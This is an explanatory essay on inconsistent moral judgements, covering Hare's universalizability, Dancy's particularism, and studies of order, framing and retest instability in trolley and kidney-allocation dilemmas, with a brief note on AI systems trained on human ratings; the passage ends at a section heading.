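# Inconsistent moral judgements: why people condemn some practices and excuse others, and what this shows about moral reasoning

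## What makes two moral judgements inconsistent

People often condemn one act and excuse another that looks morally the same. For example, a voter may call one politician's lie a disgrace and dismiss a similar lie by another politician as ordinary campaigning. Philosophers ask when such pairs of judgements involve a mistake in reasoning, and psychologists ask what produces them. Both questions matter to developers of AI systems, because they train some systems on human ratings of right and wrong, and those ratings contain the same mismatches. A verdict here means a person's judgement that a particular act is right, wrong, permissible or excusable, and it is surprisingly hard to say when two verdicts actually conflict.

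Take someone who condemns killing dogs for food and eats pork. Suppose she would also say, if asked, that killing a pig for food is permissible. (Without that supposition she has one verdict and one habit, which is a different matter.) Psychologists have studied how meat-eaters defend the practice, but the logic of the pair needs none of their data. She holds:

1. Killing a dog for food is wrong.
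2. Killing a pig for food is not wrong.

These do not contradict each other. One is about dogs and the other is about pigs, and both could be true. A contradiction appears only with two further sentences:

3. No morally relevant difference separates killing a dog for food from killing a pig for food.
4. If no morally relevant difference separates two acts, then both are wrong or neither is.

A morally relevant difference is one that justifies judging the two cases differently. From 1, 3 and 4 it follows that killing a pig for food is wrong, which contradicts 2. She can remove the contradiction by giving up any of the four claims, and logic alone does not determine which. She might stop excusing pork, stop objecting to dog meat, or reject 3 by naming a difference, such as that dogs live with people as companions.

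A person's moral judgements are inconsistent when she reaches different verdicts on two cases but accepts, on reflection, that there is no morally relevant difference between them. She has to accept this herself. An observer who thinks dogs and pigs are morally alike has so far found only a disagreement with her. This makes inconsistency harder to prove than it usually seems in everyday arguments. It also means that a person with enough bad excuses might never count as inconsistent. Requiring reflection limits this problem, because an excuse has to survive her asking whether she would accept it in other cases too.

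### Hare and the requirement to judge like cases alike

Sentence 4 is the requirement of consistency. R. M. Hare, a British moral philosopher, gave it a well-known modern form in *Freedom and Reason* (1963), where he called it universalizability. In the chapter *Descriptive Meaning*, he began with ordinary description. Anyone who calls one tomato red is committed to calling anything relevantly like it red. Hare held that moral judgements also have descriptive content and carry the same commitment. According to Lemasters, in *Hare on Universalizability*, a person with different moral opinions about apparently similar cases must produce a principle that separates them, or at least admit that one exists, or else concede that these opinions are not moral judgements. Hare considered a breach of the requirement a logical error, but he did not think that any particular moral view followed from the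 requirement alone.

In Hare's example, A owes money to B, B owes money to C, and the law lets creditors imprison their debtors. B wants to say "I ought to put A into prison". By universalizability, he must then accept that anyone in his position ought to do the same, and so that C ought to imprison him. Hare also held that moral judgements are prescriptive, so to assent sincerely to "C ought to imprison me" is to assent to "let C imprison me". B cannot bring himself to do that, so he has to withdraw his judgement about A. According to the Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy's *Richard Mervyn Hare*, the argument still holds if B owes nobody anything, because his principle also covers the imaginary case in which he is the debtor.

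B can avoid inconsistency in some ways. He can decline to make a moral judgement. He can be what Hare called a fanatic, someone so attached to the principle that debtors belong in prison that he would go there himself. Hare thought B would most likely claim that the two cases differ. Hare tested such claims by swapping the roles. B may count a property as relevant only if he would still count it when somebody else has it, so the mere fact that he is B and not A is never relevant.

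This works well against people who make exceptions for themselves. It does less to the pork-eater than one might expect. Hare separated universal principles, which mention no individuals, from general ones, which cover a wide class of acts, and a principle can be universal while being as specific as anyone likes. "Never kill dogs for food, but pigs are fair game" names no individual dog or pig, so it passes. To press her further one would have to put her in the pig's place. Hare's later theory, on which a moral judge must give equal weight to the preferences of everyone affected, presumably reaches that far, but by then the argument rests on a claim about whose preferences count, and plenty of people reject that claim. (Hare became a near-vegetarian himself, and gave gardening more of the credit than argument.)

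Don Locke, one of the critics Lemasters discusses, complained that universalizability amounts to a "shattering triviality", that cases are alike unless they are different. Much of this complaint is right, because the requirement doesn't specify which differences are relevant, and nearly every real quarrel about a double standard is about that. Still, even a trivial requirement constrains a person to some extent once they have accepted sentence 3.

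Alasdair MacIntyre denied that all moral judgements are universalizable. He took from Jean-Paul Sartre the case of a French student in the Second World War who must choose between joining de Gaulle's forces and staying with his mother. MacIntyre argued that the student may choose one course while allowing that someone in the same position could choose the other without blame. Locke replied that one can withhold blame and still think the other person's choice wrong. MacIntyre added that we may blame a man for moral inconsistency but we do not find his words meaningless. That is true, but people also understand flat contradictions, so it hardly shows that moral inconsistency is not a logical fault.

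### Dancy and reasons that change sides

Jonathan Dancy, another British philosopher, took Hare as his immediate opponent, according to the Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy's *Moral Particularism and Moral Generalism* (2016). Dancy defends particularism, the view that sound moral judgement does not depend on principles. He bases this view mainly on what he calls the holism of reasons, the idea that a feature that counts for an act in one case may count against it in another and make no difference in a third.

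Dancy argues for holism first outside ethics. His Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy entry, *Moral Particularism*, uses the example of a thing that looks red. Normally that is a reason to believe it is red. For someone who has just taken a drug that makes blue things look red, the same appearance is a reason to believe the thing is blue, and is no longer even an outweighed reason to believe it is red. Dancy thinks moral reasons behave the same way. Wiping a torturer's brow may be considerate, but that is no reason to do it. Levine, in *Jonathan Dancy's particularism*, shows what is unusual about this view with a case of adultery, which may involve deceit, promise-breaking, pleasure and love. Even people who cannot judge the whole case tend to assume that each of these features always counts in the same direction, for or against. Dancy rejects that assumption.

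Dancy and Hare may not actually disagree. Dancy takes universalizability to imply that a reason in one context is a reason of the same kind in every context. The Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy notes that this reading is open to objection, and a principle as specific as Hare allowed could include the drug or the torturer as a condition. Generalists, who think that moral thought depends on principles, also point out that reasons could change with context in regular ways that someone could write down.

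Generalists and particularists disagree less in practice. Both accept that two cases which deserve different verdicts must differ in some way, but they disagree about what the judge must provide. A generalist may demand a principle that distinguishes the cases, while a particularist may accept a reason. Dancy mentions an even weaker requirement, that some difference exists, even if the judge has no idea what it is.

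Suppose the pork-eater objects to eating dogs because they are companions. The generalist turns this into the principle that nobody may eat companion animals, and asks her about pet pigs and feral dogs. The particularist lets her say that companionship matters in this case without yet deciding whether it matters for a pet pig. A particularist would also distrust the inference that companionship makes no difference in one case because it made none in another.

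The obvious worry is special pleading, since any two acts differ in some way and a person in bad faith will find a difference to cite. Dancy's remedy is to look again, as hard as one can, at whether the case is really so different, and he adds that appeals to principle were never infallible either. That may be enough advice for an honest judge, but it gives an outsider very little to check. Researchers therefore have a practical reason to ask people for principles, even if Dancy is right about ethics.

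### Four complaints that sound alike

People use the word "inconsistent" for at least four things. The dog and the pig can illustrate all of them.

As described so far, the pork-eater makes two conflicting judgements, that killing dogs is wrong and that killing pigs is fine. Holding one person or group to a stricter rule than another for the same conduct is usually called a double standard.

A verdict can conflict with a stated principle. Suppose someone declares that killing animals for food is wrong and then approves of a pork dinner. Whether this is a contradiction depends on what kind of principle she meant. Dancy distinguishes absolute principles, under which every act of a given type is wrong overall, from contributory ones, under which a feature of an act only counts against it. She has contradicted herself if she meant an absolute principle, but if she meant a contributory one, she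 may think that something else outweighed the killing. A survey question that asks only whether she agrees with the principle doesn't show which kind she meant.

A person can also act against her own verdict. She might think killing pigs is wrong and eat pork anyway, in which case her verdicts on dogs and pigs match but her conduct doesn't follow them. Dancy calls this backsliding and separates it from special pleading, where a person thinks the act is wrong for others but not for herself. The special pleader has made a second verdict that conflicts with the first. Backsliding is hard for Hare to explain, because he holds that anyone who sincerely judges "I ought" also wills to act. He first replied that the backslider either is psychologically unable to act on the judgement or is using "ought" in a weakened sense.

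Finally, a person may give unequal attention to equal wrongs. She condemns both killings when asked, but she campaigns against the dog-meat trade and never mentions pig farms. Public anger at some wrongs and silence about comparable ones is called selective outrage. Her judgements don't conflict, because not mentioning pig farms doesn't mean she approves of them. She may have limited time, or think that one campaign has better prospects. Researchers who only ask people what is right and wrong would miss this and most backsliding. To find either, they need a record of what people do and what they speak up about.

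### What might produce a mismatch

When verdicts or attention do come apart, the cause could be any of the following, and several may operate at once:

- a real difference: the judge has noticed something that justifies the two responses;
- unstable judgement: she would answer the very same question differently next week;
- the way of asking: the order or wording of the questions moves her answer;
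- an unstated principle: she follows a rule that fits both verdicts but cannot put it into words;
- a principle picked to fit: she wants a certain verdict and reaches for whichever principle delivers it, a form of motivated moral reasoning (reasoning about right and wrong that steers towards a wanted conclusion);
- self-interest: she takes part in one of the practices, or gains from it;
- group allegiance: loyalty to a party, nation or other group affects her verdicts on members and opponents;
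- factual belief: she thinks that the two acts had different causes or effects;
- selective attention: one of the wrongs has never come to her notice, or never beside the other.

Instability, partisanship and unstated principles produce different patterns of judgement. An unstable judge should err in both directions, while a partisan should err mostly in favour of her own side. Someone following an unstated principle should give the same answers when the names and incidental details change. Researchers need carefully designed cases to detect these patterns.

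### Trolleys, matched pairs and two kinds of experiment

In the most famous cases, a runaway trolley is heading for five people. In one, a bystander can turn it onto a side track, where it will kill one person. In the other, the only way to save the five is to push a large man off a footbridge into the trolley's path. Most people accept turning the trolley but reject the push. Philippa Foot devised the first version of the problem in 1967, and Judith Jarvis Thomson later added the footbridge case.

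Consequentialism is the view that acts are right or wrong according to their results. A consequentialist who counts only the lives at stake finds no relevant difference between the cases, since one person dies and five live in both. Deontology is the view that some acts are wrong even when their results are better. A Kantian deontologist can cite Immanuel Kant's rule against treating a person merely as a means, because the man on the bridge is used to stop the trolley.

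Other deontologists rely on the difference between doing harm and allowing it. *Shouldn't it matter to the victim* illustrates this difference with a driver, Maria, who must choose between her own life and Wilfred's. It seems permissible for her to save herself instead of him, but not to run him over in order to survive. So whether the common pair of trolley verdicts is inconsistent may depend on what the person holding them accepts on reflection. Consequentialists can also defend the pair to some extent, because they often separate the standard that makes acts right from the guides people should follow day to day, and "don't push people off bridges" is a sensible guide.

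Experimenters try to use matched pairs of cases that differ only in the feature under test, such as who acts or who is harmed. The trolley and footbridge cases are a rather poor match because they differ in physical contact, distance and the use of the victim's body. Dogs and pigs are an even poorer match. A better pair would describe the same animal, living and dying in the same way, and change only whether a family had kept it as a pet.

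In a between-subjects design, different people see the two cases. Suppose that 60 per cent of one group approve of the first act and 40 per cent of a similar group approve of the second. The feature evidently affects verdicts, but no particular person has been inconsistent, because nobody has judged both cases. The share of people who would judge the two cases differently could be anything from 20 per cent to 100 per cent. If 50 per cent of each group approved, that share could be anything from zero to 100 per cent.

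In a within-subjects design, the same people see both cases, so the experimenter can count individuals whose answers differ. However, the first answer can influence the second. A person who notices the comparison may adjust her answers to look consistent. The order of presentation can also shift verdicts on hypothetical cases, even among professional philosophers, according to the Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy's *Moral Reasoning*. Researchers can vary the order from person to person, which averages out the effect across the group but does not remove it from any one person's pair of answers.

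Neither design alone can establish moral inconsistency as defined above, because two different answers don't show that sentence 3 is true. Someone still has to ask the judge whether she sees a relevant difference and let her adjust her principles and verdicts to each other until they fit, a process philosophers call reflective equilibrium.

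## How verdicts shift with time, order and wording

People sometimes change their verdict on an act when nothing about the act has changed. Anyone who claims that a pair of verdicts shows bias needs to know how often this happens. If a voter would excuse a lie this week and condemn the same lie next week, we may learn very little about her loyalties when she excuses one politician's lie and condemns another's.

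### The same dilemma a week later

Paul Rehren and Walter Sinnott-Armstrong gave 288 people, nearly all of them in the United Kingdom, six dilemmas in which someone could prevent five deaths by causing one. Participants rated each act on a seven-point scale from "definitely should do it" to "definitely should not do it", then rated the same acts again six to eight days later. The second set used different names for the characters, to make the dilemmas harder to recognise, but each person got them in the same order.

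The two sets of ratings had an average correlation of .66, where 1 would be a perfect match. This is slightly below the .70 that psychologists often treat as adequate for a questionnaire. Despite this correlation, 49 per cent of ratings on average changed from one week to the next, typically by about two points. In 14 per cent of cases the person crossed the midpoint, from "should" to "should not" or the reverse. Some of these people may have been nearly undecided and moved only from 3 to 5, but the average reversal was 3.56 points, more than half the length of the scale.

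A few careless participants probably didn't produce most of the reversals. Forty-six per cent of participants never reversed a rating on the six dilemmas. If every rating had the same 14 per cent chance of reversing, about 40 per cent of participants would have no reversals (0.86 to the sixth power). So the reversals were spread across participants almost as widely as they would be by chance.

Trolley-style dilemmas are also strange and deliberately hard, so people might waver on them more than on other moral questions. Rehren and Sinnott-Armstrong compared their result with retest correlations for other moral questionnaires, which ran from .44 to .82, and the dilemmas did not stand out. (The other studies used different scales and different delays, so this is a rough comparison.)

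These reversals would matter less if people had thought again and changed their minds. To check, Rehren and Sinnott-Armstrong invited the participants to a third session a week later, and 241 gave usable answers. A change of mind that rests on a reason should usually last, but people who had reversed a rating between the first two sessions had about five times the odds of reversing again between the second and third. Tests of open-minded and reflective thinking hardly predicted who would change. About 16 per cent of participants said that thinking or talking about the dilemmas had changed their mind on at least one, but these people accounted for less than a fifth of the reversals. The self-reports are weak evidence, because people often misreport why they changed an answer, but they are consistent with the other results.

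Growing confidence doesn't explain the changes either, because the second ratings were no more extreme than the first. The remaining explanations are mood, tiredness, inattention and other passing influences, which the study did not test. People may also judge more steadily when a real decision depends on it. Either way, psychologists who use a single dilemma to classify people as consequentialists or deontologists would classify about one person in seven differently a week later.

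### Who should get the kidney

In *Moral Change or Noise?*, Keswani, Cousins and colleagues (2025) asked people to choose which of two hypothetical patients should receive the only available kidney. Eight features described each patient: dependent children, years of life gained from the transplant, years on the waiting list, expected working hours, past drinking, past violent crimes, obesity and the chance of rejecting the organ. Participants completed up to five sessions of 60 comparisons, about two days apart on average. Six of the comparisons came up twice in every session. Keswani and colleagues analysed the 404 of the 1,410 participants who gave valid answers in at least three sessions.

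The six repeated comparisons differed in how much the features conflicted. In one of the easier ones, patient A would gain 15 years of life and patient B 10, but B did better on the other seven features. For example, B had two children and A had none, B had waited six years longer, and B had no violent crimes to A's two. In the comparisons with the most conflict, four features favoured each patient.

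Keswani and colleagues measured response stability as the share of times a person gave her most frequent answer to a repeated comparison. A score of 1 means she never changed her answer, and 0.5 means she split evenly. (One sentence in the paper defines the measure as the share of answers that deviate, but only the opposite reading fits the formula and the range of 0.5 to 1.) On average, people changed their answers around 6 to 20 per cent of the time, depending on the comparison. If that is the share of answers that differ from a person's usual one, pairs of her answers will differ more often. Someone who departs at random from her usual answer 20 per cent of the time will give different answers to the same question in 32 per cent of pairs (2 × 0.2 × 0.8).

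People were clearly less stable on comparisons that were hard for them. Keswani and colleagues used each person's choices in the other comparisons to estimate how much weight she gave each feature. They used those weights to score both patients, and counted a comparison as hard for her when the scores were close. People were also less stable when their choices drew on more features, and slightly less stable when they took longer to answer.

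Keswani and colleagues conclude from these patterns that the changes are not just random noise, because they are related to how people deliberate. The link with difficulty doesn't really support this, because people who simply added random noise to fixed priorities would also change their answers most on the hard comparisons. In the model used to score difficulty, the logarithm of the odds of choosing patient A over patient B equals A's score minus B's score. When the scores are equal, a person is equally likely to choose either patient, and two of her answers to the same comparison will disagree half the time. When the scores are two units apart, she chooses the favoured patient 88 per cent of the time, and two answers disagree only 21 per cent of the time.

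The priorities themselves may also have shifted. Keswani and colleagues fitted a separate model to each person's 60 choices in each session, then measured how often the models from two sessions picked the same patient in 10,000 random comparisons, correcting for chance agreement. This measure, which they call model stability, fell slightly as the gap between sessions grew. When they split participants at the median on both measures, 147 people were stable on both, 153 were unstable on both, and 104 were stable on only one.

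People with stable answers tended to rely more and more on the feature they considered most important, perhaps because they had worked out what mattered to them or because they had got tired of reading eight features. People who were unstable on both measures used many features throughout, and the weights they gave them changed a lot between sessions. Some of that change is probably an artefact, because estimates of eight weights from 60 inconsistent choices will vary even if the person's priorities don't.

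Unstable people were also harder to predict. When Keswani and colleagues trained models on each person's own choices, the error rate was 16 percentage points higher for people who were unstable on both measures than for people who were stable on both. The gap was only 5 points for a language model (GPT-2) trained on everybody's pooled choices, but that model made more errors for every group. This is roughly what one should expect, since no model can reliably predict an answer that the person would not repeat, and the same limit applies to any AI system that learns from human ratings. Keswani and colleagues accept that choices alone do not show why someone changed; researchers would have to ask people for their reasons to find out.

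### How many mismatches chance produces

These studies make it possible to work out how often an unbiased but unsteady judge would give different verdicts on similar cases. Suppose a judge's settled view is that two cases deserve the same verdict, but each time she judges one of them she has a 10 per cent chance of departing from that view, independently of how she judges the other. Her verdicts will differ if she slips on only one case. The chance that she slips on only the first is 0.1 × 0.9, or 9 per cent, and the chance that she slips on only the second is the same, so she gives mismatched verdicts 18 per cent of the time.

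An error rate of 10 per cent is a realistic assumption. By the same formula, the 14 per cent of reversals in Rehren and Sinnott-Armstrong's study implies an error rate of just under 8 per cent. The rates for the harder kidney comparisons may be closer to 20 per cent.

Out of 1,000 such judges, none of them biased, about 180 would condemn one act and excuse the other. About 90 would condemn only the first act and about 90 only the second. If the acts were the same lie told by an ally and by an opponent, and 150 people condemned only the opponent while 30 condemned only the ally, the total would still be 180. But chance could not easily explain the imbalance, so it is better evidence of bias than the total number of mismatches.

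Even an imbalance can mislead if one case is harder than the other. Suppose everybody's settled view is that both acts are wrong, but people mistakenly excuse the first act 20 per cent of the time and the second 5 per cent of the time. Then 19 per cent of judges will condemn only the second act (0.2 × 0.95) and 4 per cent will condemn only the first (0.8 × 0.05). This looks like strong favouritism but is entirely noise. An experimenter can guard against it by asking each question twice and comparing how often people change their answer to each. Experimenters seldom do this, presumably in part because few people like answering the same question twice.

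### Which case comes first

Random slips cancel out across a large group, so if the average verdict moves when the experimenter changes something about the questions, the change has had a systematic effect.

The order in which people see trolley cases affects how they judge them. Some philosophers doubted that this mattered for philosophy, because most of the early experiments had tested people with no philosophical training. Daily Nous' *Intuitive Expertise in Moral Judgments* calls this the expertise defence. To test it, the philosopher Eric Schwitzgebel and the psychologist Fiery Cushman compared professional philosophers with other academics and with non-academics in *Expertise in Moral Reasoning?* (2012). They varied the order of several kinds of paired cases and found effects of about the same size in all the groups.

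*The Instability of Philosophers' Judgments about Hypothetical Moral Scenarios* (Schwitzgebel, 2011) reports that philosophers' judgements of trolley-type pairs varied with the order of the cases. When philosophers saw a case like the footbridge push before one like turning the trolley, 73 per cent rated the two as morally equivalent, but only 54 per cent did when the order was reversed. Among philosophers with a doctorate in ethics, the figures were 75 and 50 per cent. Schwitzgebel and Cushman found similar effects for moral luck (a drunk driver who hits a tree or hits a girl) and for acts and omissions (snatching a drowning person's life vest or failing to offer one).

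In a 2015 follow-up, *Philosophers' Biased Judgments Persist Despite Training, Expertise and Reflection*, Schwitzgebel and Cushman tested whether the effect came from careless answers or from philosophers who had no fixed opinion. They recruited 497 people with graduate degrees in philosophy and 921 with graduate degrees in other subjects. Half of the participants were told to consider arguments on both sides and other ways of describing the case, and had to wait at least 15 seconds before answering. They took about twice as long to answer as the other half, but the order affected them just as much.

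Across all participants, 45 per cent rated the push and the switch alike when the push came first, compared with 24 per cent when the switch came first. Most of this difference came from ratings of the switch. On a scale from 1 (extremely good) to 7 (extremely bad), people gave the switch an average of 3.2 when they saw it first and 4.2 when they saw it second. The push moved only from 5.5 to 5.2. People who have just condemned the push seem to carry some of that condemnation over to the switch, while approving of the switch first seems to have little effect on how they rate the push.

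Schwitzgebel and Cushman found no evidence that familiarity made a difference. Philosophers who said they were experts on these cases, or that they already had a stable opinion about them, shifted as much as the others. Among professors who specialised in ethics, 26 per cent rated the pair alike when the switch case came first, compared with 56 per cent when it came second. This shift was larger than the one among other philosophers, but the group was small and the difference could be due to chance. Schwitzgebel and Cushman found this surprising and said they still expected the effect to disappear at some level of expertise.

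The results for general principles were less consistent. In 2012, the order of the cases also affected whether philosophers endorsed the doctrine of double effect, the principle that killing someone as a means to saving others is worse than killing someone as a side effect. In 2015 it did not, and 59 per cent endorsed the doctrine after seeing the switch case first, compared with 62 per cent after seeing it second.

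The order of the cases can reasonably affect a newcomer's verdict. Someone who sees the push first may learn something from it, such as that the case involves using a person, and then look harder at the switch. This defence is much less plausible for a professor who has taught both cases for years and presumably learns nothing new from seeing them again. A better defence, perhaps, is that some philosophers have never claimed a firm verdict on the switch and would not rest an argument on one. But this is less reassuring because people who said their opinions were stable shifted too.

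The order of the cases matters a good deal for research on inconsistency. An experimenter would find that about three quarters of people draw a moral distinction between the switch and the push if the switch comes first, but a little over half do if the push comes first.

### Describing the same choice differently

Verdicts can also change when a case is described differently but its facts stay the same. Psychologists call this a framing effect, and some also use the term for order effects. In their 2015 study, Schwitzgebel and Cushman used a version of a well-known problem by Amos Tversky and Daniel Kahneman. A disease will kill 800 people unless someone acts. One programme saves 200 people for certain. The other has a one-in-four chance of saving all 800 and a three-in-four chance of saving nobody, so on average it also saves 200. The alternative wording describes the same outcomes in terms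 of deaths. Under the first programme, 600 people will die. Under the second, there is a one-in-four chance that nobody will die and a three-in-four chance that all 800 will.

Among philosophers, 79 per cent preferred the gamble when they read about deaths, compared with 32 per cent when they read about people saved. The figures for the other academics were 83 and 43 per cent. The study mixed this problem with a similar one about a nuclear accident, and the results were much the same. Philosophers who already knew about framing effects were just as susceptible to them.

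David Mandel, a psychologist, has suggested that these answers may be rational. If people read "200 will be saved" as "at least 200 will be saved", and "600 will die" as "at least 600 will die", they are comparing different options under the two wordings. Schwitzgebel and Cushman reply that the pattern should then have been just as strong when participants saw a second problem with the opposite wording, but their preferences there were closer to an even split. They also think experts would know the numbers are meant to be exact. At least their first point seems right, since a fixed reading of the words should have had the same effect in both problems.

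The wording of the question has a smaller effect. In *Wording effects in moral judgments*, online participants judged 15 short cases using one of four words, and they called acts "wrong" or "inappropriate" more readily than "forbidden" or "blameworthy". *It's not right but it's permitted* describes what appears to be the same experiment, and reports that the choice of word accounted for about 2 per cent of the overall variation in answers. The words also differ in meaning, so someone can call an act wrong but not blameworthy without having changed her mind.

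### Judging cases alone or side by side

People can rank two acts differently depending on whether they judge them separately or together. In *Moral preference reversals*, Landy, Lemli and colleagues (2024) ran six studies, with 719 participants in total, comparing killing one person directly to save many others with killing one person indirectly to save a few. People rated the direct killing as worse when they judged each act alone, but the indirect killing as worse when they judged the two together. This is probably because "many" and "a few" are hard to evaluate without a comparison, whereas killing somebody directly seems bad even on its own.

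Landy and colleagues also found that judgements varied with the task. In a matching task, people typically adjust one option until it is as good as the other, which indirectly shows which option they favour. Participants favoured the direct killing more often in matching than when they chose between the acts or rated them. Those who reversed their rankings tended to trust their intuitions more. Landy and colleagues see these findings as support for the view that people construct at least some moral judgements on the spot, to suit the task.

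Between-subjects and within-subjects designs may give different answers about which act people consider worse, even if the experimenter runs both perfectly, because only within-subjects designs let people compare the acts. This makes it awkward to choose between the two designs.

### Are the shifts large enough to matter?

Sinnott-Armstrong has argued that framing effects make moral intuitions unreliable, so that nobody is justified in relying on them without further support. Demaree-Cotton (2014), in *Do Framing Effects Make Moral Intuitions Unreliable?*, replies that framing effects must be large to make moral intuitions unreliable.

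In a study by Jonathan Haidt and Jonathan Baron, Nick sells Kathy a car and lies to her about a likely defect. The two are strangers in one version and friends in the other. When participants read the strangers version first, 88 per cent judged the lie worse if Kathy was a friend. When they read the friends version first, 66 per cent did. From this 22-point difference, Demaree-Cotton infers that a random participant had a 78 per cent chance of judging the same way under either order. Across the significant order and wording effects she collected, that chance averaged 80 per cent and ranged from 60 to 96 per cent.

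Sinnott-Armstrong suggested that a belief is unjustified if its probability of error is as high as 45 per cent. Demaree-Cotton thinks that 80 per cent reliability is probably good enough, at least for a belief that further evidence could overturn. She could have claimed slightly more, because someone whose verdict flips is wrong under only one of the two frames. If both frames are equally common, a 20 per cent chance of flipping adds only about 10 percentage points to the error rate. She also expects weaker effects on everyday questions about which people have strong opinions. McDonald's (2021) meta-analysis of 146 experiments with 49,564 participants gives her some support. The average effect in between-subjects designs was 0.5 standard deviations, falling to 0.22 standard deviations after a correction for publication bias.

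In any between-subjects comparison, the gap between the groups is only the smallest possible share of people who would switch. Here that minimum is 22 per cent, but the true share could be as high as 46 per cent. The gap equals the true share only if the frame pushes everyone in the same direction.

Frames do sometimes push people in opposite directions. Demaree-Cotton's own table includes a study by Kevin Tobia, Wesley Buckwalter and Stephen Stich about a man who can save a group of captives by shooting one of them. Among non-philosophers, 19 per cent said that he was obliged to shoot when the story called him "you", and 53 per cent when it called him "Jim". Among philosophers, the figures were 36 and 9 per cent. In an equal mixture of the two groups, the averages would be about 28 and 31 per cent, and an experimenter would probably conclude that the wording hardly mattered. Yet at least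 30 per cent of the mixture would have answered differently under the other wording. (Demaree-Cotton doubts that this change of wording is morally irrelevant, since people know things about themselves that they don't know about Jim. That is a fair point, but it doesn't rescue the subtraction.)

In *Moral framing effects within subjects*, Rehren and Sinnott-Armstrong (2021) argue more generally that between-subjects designs alone cannot accurately estimate how much framing affects people. They tested four types of framing effect on the same people and concluded that the results strengthen the case against the reliability of some moral judgements. However, nothing here shows that framing would change many people's minds about torture.

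Demaree-Cotton also considers that several frames may act at once outside the laboratory. If three independent influences each had a 20 per cent chance of determining a verdict, there would be a 49 per cent chance that at least one did. Since such a verdict is wrong only about half the time, this would add about 24 per cent to the error rate, well short of Sinnott-Armstrong's 45 per cent but more than twice what a single influence would add. She notes that nobody had tested whether such influences are independent.

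Some people would change their answer even if the wording stayed the same, and this random instability complicates both kinds of estimate. It largely cancels out when experimenters compare group percentages, so Demaree-Cotton's 80 per cent does not account for these people. A within-subjects study wrongly counts them as influenced by the wording. To separate random changes from framing effects, an experimenter would need a control group that answers the same version twice, and would then subtract its rate of change from the rate among people who saw both versions.

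## Unstated principles behind verdicts that look inconsistent

A person's moral judgements can stay the same from week to week, regardless of how the questions are worded or ordered, and still look inconsistent. This can happen when she follows a rule that an observer doesn't know about and that she may not be able to state herself. Similarly, English speakers say "a big red bus" and reject "a red big bus", but few can state the grammatical rule for ordering adjectives.

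An unstated moral principle may be just a set of weights. Suppose someone gives one civilian death in a war the same weight as the deaths of three soldiers. She would oppose bombing a town if it saved two soldiers for each civilian killed, and support it if it saved four. She applies the same ratio in both cases, though an observer might think she was a deontologist in the first and a consequentialist in the second.

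Explaining verdicts by an unstated principle is easy to abuse, because anyone can invent a rule to fit a handful of verdicts after the fact. Researchers therefore need to show that the same feature shifts verdicts across many stories. They can then ask people whether they know what changed their verdicts.

### Action, intention and contact

Cushman, Young and Hauser (2006), in *The Role of Conscious Reasoning and Intuition in Moral Judgment*, tested three principles:

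- action: causing harm by doing something is worse than causing equal harm by failing to do something;
- intention: harming someone as a means to a goal is worse than causing equal harm as a foreseen side effect;
- contact: harming someone by touching them is worse than causing equal harm without touching them.

The intention principle is the doctrine of double effect. Cushman and colleagues wrote matched pairs of scenarios to separate it from the other principles. Four of their scenarios involve a runaway boxcar heading for five people. Frank pushes a man off a footbridge so that the man's body slows the boxcar. Evan does the same by pulling a lever that drops the man. Jeff declines to pull a lever that would stop the man from falling. Dennis pulls a lever to divert the boxcar onto a side track, and as a side effect the lever drops a man in front of it there. Frank and Evan differ in contact,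 Evan and Jeff in action, and Evan and Dennis in intention.

In an online study, 332 participants rated 32 scenarios on a scale from 1 (forbidden) through 4 (permissible) to 7 (obligatory). Six pairs of scenarios tested each of the three principles. Average ratings differed in the predicted direction in all 18 pairs, and the difference was statistically significant in all but one.

In the boxcar ratings, Evan's act scored 1.07 points higher than Frank's, and Dennis's scored 0.50 points higher than Evan's. So about two thirds of the gap between Frank and Dennis, which is the usual contrast between the footbridge and the switch, came from physical contact, and only a third from using the man as a means. Kant's rule against using people, which some philosophers cite to defend the common pair of trolley verdicts, applies only to the smaller part of the difference.

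Cushman and colleagues then showed participants some of their pairs side by side and asked why they had rated one act worse than the other. They asked only about pairs where the participant had followed the principle. The table gives the share of explanations of each type, and one explanation could count as more than one type.

| Explanation | Action | Intention | Contact |
|---|---|---|---|
| Named a difference that fits the ratings | 81% | 32% | 60% |
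| Named a principle that does not fit them | 6% | 16% | 10% |
| Unsure how to justify the ratings | 5% | 22% | 4% |
| Denied any moral difference | 2% | 17% | 13% |
| Claimed a slip, or assumed facts not in the story | 10% | 29% | 32% |

Most people could state the action principle, but fewer than a third could explain their ratings when those followed the intention principle. When the cases differed in physical contact, people usually noticed the difference but sometimes rejected it as a reason for their judgements. One participant admitted to having been fooled because pulling a line had seemed more passive than pushing a man, a view the participant now found hard to defend.

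That participant was morally inconsistent in the sense used here, because they rejected the distinction on reflection. A participant who is merely unsure why she rated Evan below Dennis has not shown this inconsistency, since she might accept the doctrine of double effect as soon as someone explained it to her.

Random slips could produce some of these results. If a person's two ratings differ by accident, she has no principle to report, and "I pressed the wrong button" may be true. Accidents should make up a larger share of the differences where a principle's real effect is small, and the action principle had the largest effects on average. But the intention and contact principles had effects of about the same size, and participants could explain the contact pairs nearly twice as often as the intention pairs. Cushman and colleagues also adjusted for the size of the difference in each pair,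 and the principles still differed in how well people could explain them.

People who can state a principle may not have consciously used it to reach their verdicts. Someone looking at two stories side by side may notice the difference and offer it as her reason. Cushman and colleagues acknowledge that their method is better at ruling out conscious reasoning than at establishing it.

In *A Dissociation Between Moral Judgments and Justifications*, Hauser, Cushman and colleagues (2007) found a similar gap between verdicts and explanations for the doctrine of double effect in a large online sample. Cushman and Greene (2011) use "explicit moral principle" only for a general rule that a person can put into words and reason with consciously. They point out that some of the patterns philosophers describe already appear in early childhood, when children are unlikely to have heard of double effect.

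In some cases there may be no separate moral principle to state. Cushman and Young (2011) found that the distinctions between action and omission, and between means and side effect, also influence non-moral judgements, which in turn seem to influence moral ones. Suppose someone believes only that it is wrong to cause harm intentionally. If she tends to see Evan as more of a cause of a death than Jeff, she will judge Evan more harshly without any special rule about omissions. She would not find such a rule among her moral beliefs, because the difference lies in how she understood the events.

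Edward Royzman and Jonathan Baron reported a closely related pattern in 2002, in which people consider it more moral to cause harm as a by-product than to cause it directly. Ziano, Wang and colleagues (2021), in *Perceived morality of direct versus indirect harm*, repeated one of the 2002 studies with 46 students in Hong Kong and 314 online participants in the United States. The pattern held up in these replications, but the effect was weaker, at 0.46 to 0.47 standard deviations compared with 0.70 in the original. They also replicated the earlier findings about what underlies the preference, including directness, intent, omission, the probability of harm and how harmful the act appears. "Indirect harm" therefore combines several features, and a given person's rule may involve only some of them.

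### Julie and Mark

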